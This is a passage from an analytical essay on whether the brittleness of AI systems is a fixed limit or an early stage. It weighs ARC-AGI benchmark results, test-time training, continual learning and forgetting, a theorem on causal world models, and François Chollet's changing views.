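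The version trained on written reasoning scored 28.2 percent in its first run on the hidden puzzles, compared with 26.8 percent for the original model, and later reached 44.0 percent. Most of the later gain came from the software around the model, which made better use of the competition's twelve hours and had the model write a program for each puzzle and test it on the examples. The ARC Prize Foundation had measured 42.4 percent for the original model without a time limit. Anyone who saw only the rise from 26.8 to 44.0 percent could easily credit training with an ability that the model mostly had already.

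ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task if the model has enough knowledge of the field and a program can check the results. It added that collecting the knowledge and building the checker is expensive, specialised work. This view is close to the piecemeal-repair reading, except that each repair covers a whole field.

### Training during the test

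Commercial models keep their weights fixed while they solve a puzzle. *Test-time training* instead adjusts the weights for each puzzle. The software makes extra examples by rotating the puzzle's grids or swapping their colours, trains the model on them, and then runs it to produce an answer. It restores the original weights before the next puzzle, as *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes.

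The model seems to learn the rule from the examples. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), this training raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, but the gain disappeared when the experimenters paired the examples with wrong answers. CompressARC starts with random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, so it can't have benefited from practice on other puzzles, although its designers knew the format when they built it.

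NVARC also trained on each hidden puzzle during the competition. The present method doesn't change a system's weights in use, so a defender of the fixed-limit reading could count NVARC's success as support for a new method. But the software restores the weights after each puzzle, so learning one puzzle this way doesn't make the model better at the next.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a more radical change, a solver called AlexNot that has no neural network and searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than the small networks in the table. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53 percent in the competition. But NVARC's released model averages about 29 percent alone, so the gain was small and may be due to chance.

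### What carries over to new rules

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, measured transfer directly. A system first works through 200 problems based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1, and each rule returns eight times with new grids. The system pays one point for each example it requests and each wrong answer, or 16 points if it fails the problem. It then takes two tests of 100 problems each, one on the same 25 rules and one on rules it hasn't met. Lenton and colleagues compare its costs with those of the same system after they have wiped everything it learned:

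S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U₀ is the average cost without learning, and U is the average cost after learning. An S of 0.5 means learning halved the average cost, and an S of zero means it made no difference.

The system could preserve what it learned by saving the examples, writing notes, or storing a working program for each rule. In another arrangement, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had its weights trained to imitate the moves of a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash.

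| Model and what it keeps | S, familiar rules | S, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, saved examples | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, stored programs | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM, its own notes | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GLM, notes with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM, stored programs | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Notes and programs could save a lot of work when a rule returned. On new rules, only the trained weights clearly helped, and the small savings from notes and programs were within the margin of error.

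The saving of 0.29 is evidence against a strict version of piecemeal repair, because the rules were new to the system. The puzzles are public, but the trained and wiped versions started from the same model, so earlier exposure can't easily explain the difference. Still, the new rules had the same format as the old ones, so Qwen may have learned general habits from the stronger model, such as when to request another example, rather than a better way to work out rules. This is like a model trained on ordinary clocks improving on clocks with Roman numerals, which is less impressive than improving on pressure gauges.

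Lenton and colleagues also trained Qwen on problems from two or four users at once, each with a separate set of 25 rules. This greater variety helped Qwen more with new rules. Nguyen and Trinh's 12,000 rules were even more varied but didn't help, perhaps because their puzzles differed too much from ARC's. The output had the same shape as the input in fewer than 11 percent of their generated pairs, compared with about 70 percent in ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles.

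### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 percent on a private set of puzzles, allowed no internet access, and required prize winners to publish their code. The ARC Prize Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, won with 91.25 percent. Four of the 3,543 teams passed 85 percent, the first to do so. NVARC won the previous year with 24 percent.

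Entries have to solve 240 hidden puzzles in twelve hours on four modest graphics cards. Chen therefore can't have used as much computation as some earlier records took, such as o3's on ARC-AGI-1, which cost about $4,500 per puzzle. The puzzles are also less likely to have leaked than with a commercial model, because entries run offline. The score is well above the average person's 60 percent.

The private puzzles used rules that were new to the system in a format it already knew. Competitors could practise on more than 1,000 public puzzles and design their entire systems for that one type of problem. A result like this shows that the gap in ARC-AGI-2 has closed even for open models on limited hardware, but not whether the same system would do well on other unfamiliar problems.

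Some of the year's progress seems to have come from better general models. When it had no time limit, Qwen3.8-27B, which wasn't made for the competition, far outscored NVARC's specialised system. Nguyen and Trinh got their best score, 56.67 percent on hidden puzzles, from a larger general model. To fit it on the cards, they removed over 40 percent of its specialised sub-networks, chosen partly by how often each was used on ARC puzzles. Chen's entry also used open-source models.

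The ARC-AGI-3 competition offers similar evidence. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, a winner of the competition's mid-year prize, credited its gains to better base models and the use of images rather than hand-built tools. Chen's team came second in the final results, 1.4 points behind the winner and almost 12 ahead of third place. Doing well in both competitions suggests the team's methods work in more than one format, although people could adapt the system to each.

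This favours the view that current AI is at an early stage if the general models improved without training on ARC puzzles. But their developers may well have included the public puzzles in the training data, which weakens the evidence.

### Gaps in late 2026

A top score on ARC doesn't guarantee that a model is better to work with. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, thezvi described GPT-6.2, which led ARC-AGI-3, as intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is what we would expect if progress on puzzles doesn't fully carry over to other work.

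OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of AI research tasks inside the company that agents completed alone. From March to October, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own estimates, but the gains are large for both lengths of task.

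Success still depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The last figure is surprisingly low, given how much effort companies put into training models to program. This kind of code may be harder than most, or skill at ordinary programming may not carry over well to it.

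The differences show jagged intelligence rather than brittleness. The gains since March aren't a clean test of whether improvements carry over, because OpenAI's researchers use these agents every day and have good reason to train them for this work. Progress in a field that no AI company works in would be more informative.

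## Weighing an early stage against a fixed limit

There are few clean tests of AI systems on tasks nobody trained them for, so people who expect brittleness to fade and people who expect it to last both rely on general arguments about how these systems learn. Most of these arguments start from something true but need a further premise to support any conclusion about brittleness.

### Interpolation between examples

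Gary Marcus has argued for almost three decades that neural networks break down on cases unlike their training examples. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that learns statistically from examples can only *interpolate*, which means filling in between them.
2. In use, it will meet cases that don't lie between its examples.
3. It will therefore fail on those cases, however many examples developers add.

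A simple curve shows why this is plausible. Suppose a learner sees the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and joins the points with straight lines. For 9.5 it predicts 90.5, close to the true value of 90.25. For 20 it can only extend the last line, which gives 290 instead of 400.

But a learner that uses the logarithms of the same ten examples can fit a straight line, because log y = 2 log x, and extending that line to x = 20 gives exactly 400. Whether an unfamiliar case continues the familiar pattern depends on how the system represents the cases, so Marcus's argument also requires the premise that training doesn't produce the right kind of representation.

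Some experiments suggest a fixed limit, and others suggest an early stage. The networks that learned pairs of letter operations failed on new pairs, as Marcus would expect. However, models trained on a large vocabulary passed the test with swapped roles. GPT-6 Astra later learned hidden games that people had written by hand, though OpenAI may have trained it on similar ones.

On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in his newsletter post *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and that it was vindicating to see an OpenAI product do so. He called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, and described his reaction as very tentative.

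That missing information matters. If OpenAI built a symbolic component into Astra, Marcus was right that the older method lacked something. If the network learned to write its compact notes through ordinary training, a statistical learner has acquired an ability that Marcus thought such learners couldn't acquire without help.

### Starting from language

Melanie Mitchell argues that a system shouldn't start with language if it is to have concepts like ours. People learn words for things they already know something about. The babies who stared at floating objects in the puppet shows had some idea of support long before they could say "fall". A language model starts with the words, and may learn how people use them without learning what they describe.

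Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a related argument about the physical world. The newsletter *AGI Forecasting* summarizes it with his example of a cat, which can find its way around, form an internal model of its surroundings, remember events and plan. On this view, language models only match patterns in text, and a larger one will still not understand physical reality.

The car-wash question seems to fit both arguments, since anyone who had washed a car would know where the car has to be. But the models could state this fact, and one of them usually chose driving once a prompt made it write down the task, so at least part of their trouble was in using the knowledge. Mitchell could fairly reply that someone with a proper concept of washing a car doesn't need the reminder.

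To conclude that a poor start sets a fixed limit, one must also assume that later training can't make up for it. Developers now train models on images, computer programs and attempts at practical tasks as well as on text. Astra explored, remembered and planned in games it had no instructions for. That covers much of what LeCun's cat does, although the games took place on a small grid where nothing moves until the player acts. A cleaner test would be to train one network on text first and another on video and actions first, then give both the same changed problems.

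If the network that began with video did much better, Mitchell and LeCun would have found a limit of learning from text, which developers could remove by choosing different data. This would not be a fixed limit in the sense used so far, because both networks would learn from many examples and then run with their weights fixed.

### Errors in a probabilistic system

Chaudhri argues that errors are certain in any probabilistic system. A language model picks words by probability, and wrong words usually have a small chance of being picked. Over enough tasks, even a tiny error rate makes at least one mistake almost certain, just as tiny errors can add up over a long Tower of Hanoi answer.

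This is correct, but it concerns ordinary error rather than brittleness. Chaudhri's argument also needs the premise that the error rate on unfamiliar cases can't fall to the rate on familiar ones, and nothing about probability implies this.

A program can be brittle even when nothing in it is left to chance. McCarthy called expert systems brittle, and many of them followed fixed rules that gave the same answer to the same input. People also make mistakes, so a system that is certain to make an error eventually may still be more reliable than the person it replaces.

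### What past failures predict

The argument for an early stage starts from the record of improvement:

1. Newer models have overcome one failure after another that critics had treated as a limit.
2. Researchers can add the parts that are still missing.
3. The remaining brittleness will therefore fade too.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, took this view of the missing parts in February 2026, and gave learning after release as an example.

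Forecasts from past trends have recently done well. In July 2026, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen in about three months from 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote, with some irony about people who extend lines on charts, that the score would reach the top by the end of the year. It did so by November at the latest.

How far such a record supports a forecast about the next failure depends on which failures one counts. A simple rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts as

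(s + 1) / (n + 2)

AI systems have mastered all three versions of ARC-AGI, so the rule gives a 4/5, or 80 percent, chance that they will master a fourth. But at the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet about ten other tasks. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. If we count those ten as failures, the rule gives 4/15, or 27 percent.

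Counting the ten tasks as failures is harsh, because AI systems may still succeed on them. The larger problem is that Laplace's rule treats all the attempts as alike. ARC's designers look for weaknesses in current models, and developers then choose which of those weaknesses to work on. A list of famous failures that models have overcome is therefore mainly evidence of how well developers fix known weaknesses, and much weaker evidence about weaknesses that nobody has publicised.

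The designers of expert systems could repair many failures by writing another rule, so the list of solved problems kept growing while the programs stayed hard to extend. Neural networks won't necessarily go the same way, since a list of hand-written rules has no close counterpart to transfer, the application of what was learned to new situations. But the argument that AI is at an early stage still needs evidence of transfer as well as a list of repairs.

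### What frozen weights prevent

Hassabis wants to add *continual learning*, in which a system keeps learning from what it encounters in use. Because its weights are frozen, a commercial model that has worked for a law firm for a year is no better at law than on its first day. If it tends to misread a certain kind of contract, it will keep doing so until its developers train a new version.

Notes and long contexts replace some of this learning. A model can read its client's address, the firm's house style or the reason yesterday's attempt failed, as long as someone wrote it down and the software supplies it at the right moment. Notes and context can be enough within one long task. Astra's weights were frozen while it learned the rules of each game in ARC-AGI-3, and its score rose sharply when its harness kept more of its earlier reasoning.

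Notes work less well over months. Suppose an assistant writes 2,000 tokens of notes every working day. After 250 days it has 500,000 tokens. It must either read them all before each task, which is slow and expensive, or search for the relevant ones and risk missing some. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) treats forgetting as a problem for learning within the context too, so leaving the weights unchanged doesn't necessarily prevent it.

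Skills are also harder to write down than facts. A person who has read 500 unusual scans can usually judge the next one better than someone who has only read that person's notes. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, only changes to the weights clearly helped with new puzzle rules.

### Why learning after release is hard

A developer could keep training the model on new situations as they arise, but this risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned before. This happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, so a change that makes one answer more likely also disturbs others.

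One well-known remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that older abilities depend on. In training, the developer minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new material, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value before the new training. Fᵢ estimates how much the old abilities depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a very large λ, the model forgets little but can hardly learn anything, while with λ at zero it learns freely and may forget a great deal. Researchers have since applied the method to language models, and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) cites work that used it on Gemma 2.

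Another remedy, *rehearsal*, mixes old examples into the new training. Brains may do something similar. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) draws on an older theory that people have two learning systems. The hippocampus records new events quickly, and the cortex slowly absorbs them among older memories. On this theory, an AI system with quickly written notes and slowly changing weights would be a sensible design, but commercial models lack a regular way to move information from the notes into the weights.

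Recent experiments suggest that even small amounts of such learning are difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and checked whether they could still use the earlier facts after later updates. Most previous tests had added many facts at once and checked only whether a model could repeat or recognise them.

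Using a fact is harder than repeating it. For example, a model that has learned that an office moved to Lyon should know that the staff now get French public holidays. The experimenters found that a model could stop acting on a fact while still giving it some of the extra probability it had gained in training. Some forgetting is therefore a failure to use what the weights still hold, which might be easier to repair than the loss of the fact itself.

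The paper also reviews earlier evidence that a model forgets more the further an update moves it, and that methods that restrict how the weights change move it less. This gives developers some control over forgetting. But twenty facts are far fewer than an employee learns in a month, and learning a fact isn't the same as learning to cope with an unfamiliar situation.

There is also a practical reason to leave the weights alone. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification rather than the price of computing. A released model's test reports, safety reviews and approvals all refer to one particular file. If the weights in that file change, the approvals no longer refer to the model in use.

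The paper's proposed solution lets a model learn without changing the released file. Such files often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 codes, so many exact values share a code and a small change to a weight may not change its code. The paper proves that its training can't move the weights out of the range that produces the same file. Of the other seven steps in its argument, it supports six with measurements and marks the last as open.

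However, the learning is meant to change how the model responds, even if the file stays the same. A safety review covers those responses, so an operator would probably still have to repeat some of the tests.

### Growth or a change of method

If researchers solve these problems and brittleness falls sharply, Hassabis could say that an immature technology had matured, while a defender of the fixed limit could say that a different method had replaced one that failed. The present method here means using a network with its weights fixed. Continual learning that updates the weights would therefore be a change of method, and a large benefit from it would support the fixed-limit reading. Notes and longer contexts don't change the weights, so improvements from them would support the early-stage reading.

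Those labels would matter less than when the benefit appeared. Continual learning mostly helps the second time a system meets a situation, but brittleness is often a failure the first time, when the system has had nothing to learn from yet. If Waymo's cars had learned from everything that happened to them, they would have been better prepared for the next large power cut in San Francisco, but not for the one on 20 December.

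A tester could therefore give two copies of a model a year of varied work, let only one learn from it, and then test both on situations that neither had encountered. If the copy that learned did better only on situations from its year of work, continual learning would automate piecemeal repair. It would cure brittleness only if that copy's performance also dropped less on its first attempt at something new.

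### Agents that adapt must model causes

Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which records what causes what and how strongly. Such a model can be used to predict what will happen if somebody changes one of the causes.

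The theorem measures how well an agent adapts by its *regret*, the difference between the best possible average result and the agent's own:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

U is the value of the result, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent with zero regret does as well as possible on average.

The proof works by watching when an agent changes its mind. In an invented example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for an infection. Treating an infected patient is worth 3 points, treating a healthy one costs 1 point, and doing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance of infection, treatment pays when

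3p − (1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 25 percent.

Now the doctor hears that an accident has infected a random share q of all patients, and she adapts perfectly to any value of q. An observer who doesn't know the normal infection rate, p₀, can infer it from the value of q at which she starts to treat everyone:

p₀ = (0.25 − q) / (1 − q)

If she switches at 16.7 percent, the normal rate must be 10 percent. The observer then asks what she would do if every patient had first received a vaccine. If she now switches at 20 percent, the infection rate among vaccinated patients must be 6.25 percent. The observer has learned from her decisions alone that the vaccine prevents some infections, and how many.

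An observer learns less from a doctor who adapts less well. If her regret can be as large as 0.1 points, she may switch when the chance of infection is anywhere from 22.5 to 27.5 percent, and the observer's estimates become about 7 to 13 percent without the vaccine and 3 to 9 percent with it. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't be sure that the vaccine works. Richens and Everitt show in general that errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to regret while regret is small, and that the model may omit weak causal links.

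They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes. Both results hold for any agent design and training method.

The theorem applies only if the agent can cope with changes to every variable in its environment that affects the outcome, including ones it can't observe. A system that copes with only some changes may have learned only part of the causal model, so the theorem doesn't rule out jagged intelligence. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment in a way that affects the outcome. This excludes most games and much of ordinary work, although *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to sequences of decisions in 2025.

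The agent knows what has changed, as the doctor knew q. That makes the result stronger, because an agent that doesn't know about a change still needs everything an informed agent needs.

### How both sides can use the theorem

A supporter of the early-stage reading can point out that the theorem doesn't exclude neural networks. An agent trained to do well in many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model because it can't adapt without one. It could then use that model for tasks it never trained on. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how broad ability comes from a narrow training objective.

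A supporter of the fixed limit can reply that an incentive isn't enough, because a network can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. Records of how often two things occur together generally fit more than one account of which causes the other. A network could therefore learn those frequencies perfectly, from any number of such records, and still be unable to predict what will happen when someone intervenes.

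Both replies are sound, but neither settles whether real training data contain enough information about causes. Text includes reports of experiments and accidents, in which people changed something and recorded what happened. A model trained by acting in games or software can change things itself. The theorem can't show how much a network learns about causes from such training, and Richens and Everitt explicitly leave open whether current methods are sufficient.

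They cite a 2022 experiment on Othello as an encouraging sign. When experimenters altered the network's internal picture of the board, its predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike those in training. Later tests by Vafa and colleagues were less encouraging, since their networks seemed to track only as much of the board as they needed to name a legal move. In terms of the theorem, predicting legal moves may not require adapting to many shifts, so training would not have needed to produce a complete model.

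ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 asked AI to build causal models of unfamiliar worlds and that Astra "clears this bar". A player who clicks on things and records the results is collecting the right kind of evidence, and Astra's notes linked particular controls to particular effects. But the rules of each game stayed the same while Astra played. A tester could apply the theorem's idea more closely by changing one rule mid-game, telling the model which one, and checking whether it revised only the plans that depended on that rule.

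*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that has to do well in many environments without being told which one it is in. The agent sees only its own history, so anything it knows about its present environment has to be in its memory. A commercial model's weights are frozen, so that memory is the current context and any stored notes. This may be why Astra's results depended so much on what its harness kept.

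### The comparison with a child

The idea that AI is immature gets much of its appeal from a comparison with child development. If someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, a typical four-year-old will say there is now more water. A few years later, the same child will find the question silly. So a foolish answer can come from a mind that will soon do much better, and nobody concludes from the four-year-old's answer that children have reached a fixed limit.

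Children also show how a new error can be a sign of progress. Many English-speaking children first say "went", then "goed", and later "went" again. They start by copying the word, then learn the rule that past tenses end in "-ed" and apply it too widely. A new model that fails where its predecessor succeeded may likewise have replaced a memorised answer with a rule. Researchers can check whether a child has learned the rule by asking for the past tense of an invented verb. For a model, they can test whether it does better than its predecessor on unfamiliar versions of the problem.

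But we are confident that the child will improve because we have watched many other children grow up. Nobody has watched an AI system reach a known adult form, so we can't say how far along the present ones are. Calling them immature assumes an adult stage lies ahead, which is part of what defenders of the early-stage reading have to show.

We can also infer much more from a child's age than from a model's skill at one task. A child who can do long division can almost certainly count to ten, because children generally learn easy things before hard ones. Bhatia's network, however, solved scrambled boards but failed on boards one move from the solution. If a model writes legal briefs like a lawyer of 40 and plans errands like a child of four, averaging the two into a "mental age" would not help us predict what it will do next.

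Children usually learn without a lesson that a taller glass doesn't necessarily hold more. They learn it from pouring drinks, filling baths and everything else they do. Developers, however, read about a model's failures and can train the next version on exactly those. A child's better answer is therefore stronger evidence of general growth than a new model's better answer to a famous question.

Comparing AI to a child can also lead people to underestimate how fast AI could improve. A child takes years to grow up and keeps the same brain, whereas a company can change a model's design, data or memory within months. A weakness caused by any of these could disappear far faster than a child outgrows one.

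### Chollet before and after Astra

François Chollet long argued that larger language models would not become generally intelligent, though his views have changed. In a talk summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he distinguished two kinds of abstraction. One relies on overall similarity, as in recognising a face, and deep learning is good at it. The other finds the exact steps that two problems share, as a programmer does, and he thought deep learning was weak at that.

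Chollet had already revised part of his view in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and that all intuitions about AI would need updating. In *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he explained the success as a search through possible lines of reasoning, guided by a neural network. This resembled the approach he had recommended, except that o3's "programs" were instructions in words rather than executable code.

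A year later Chollet still held that training on ever more text had reached its limit. The abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that the main theme of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one task.

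The fixed limit these statements seem to describe applies only to pretraining. Reasoning models and refinement loops can work with weights that stay fixed after training on examples and graded attempts. Chollet could be right that pretraining has stalled, and the present method, broadly defined, could still be improving.

He also made two forecasts about ARC-AGI-3. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, when the test launched, he told Fast Company that rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. In February, however, he had written that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark, and that he expected models to master it in about a year. Users quoted this post in a Hacker News thread under a comment by intenex.

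Both forecasts were right that scores would rise quickly, but they suggest different explanations. If scores rose because laboratories targeted the test, the rise is weak evidence about how AI performs in situations that nobody targeted, whereas general progress should improve performance there too.

Astra scored 99.9 percent with one harness about seven months after the February post, well ahead of his forecast. The speed alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Chollet was an early reviewer of ARC Prize's post on Astra, which called the model a "step-function change" in capability. His co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

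In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had already reported his standard for general intelligence, which is that a truly general system should not need human guidance on a particular task if ordinary people can do it without help. Astra met that standard within ARC-AGI-3, unless its training included guidance for games of this kind. ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation next, where developers would find it harder to practise on the format in advance.
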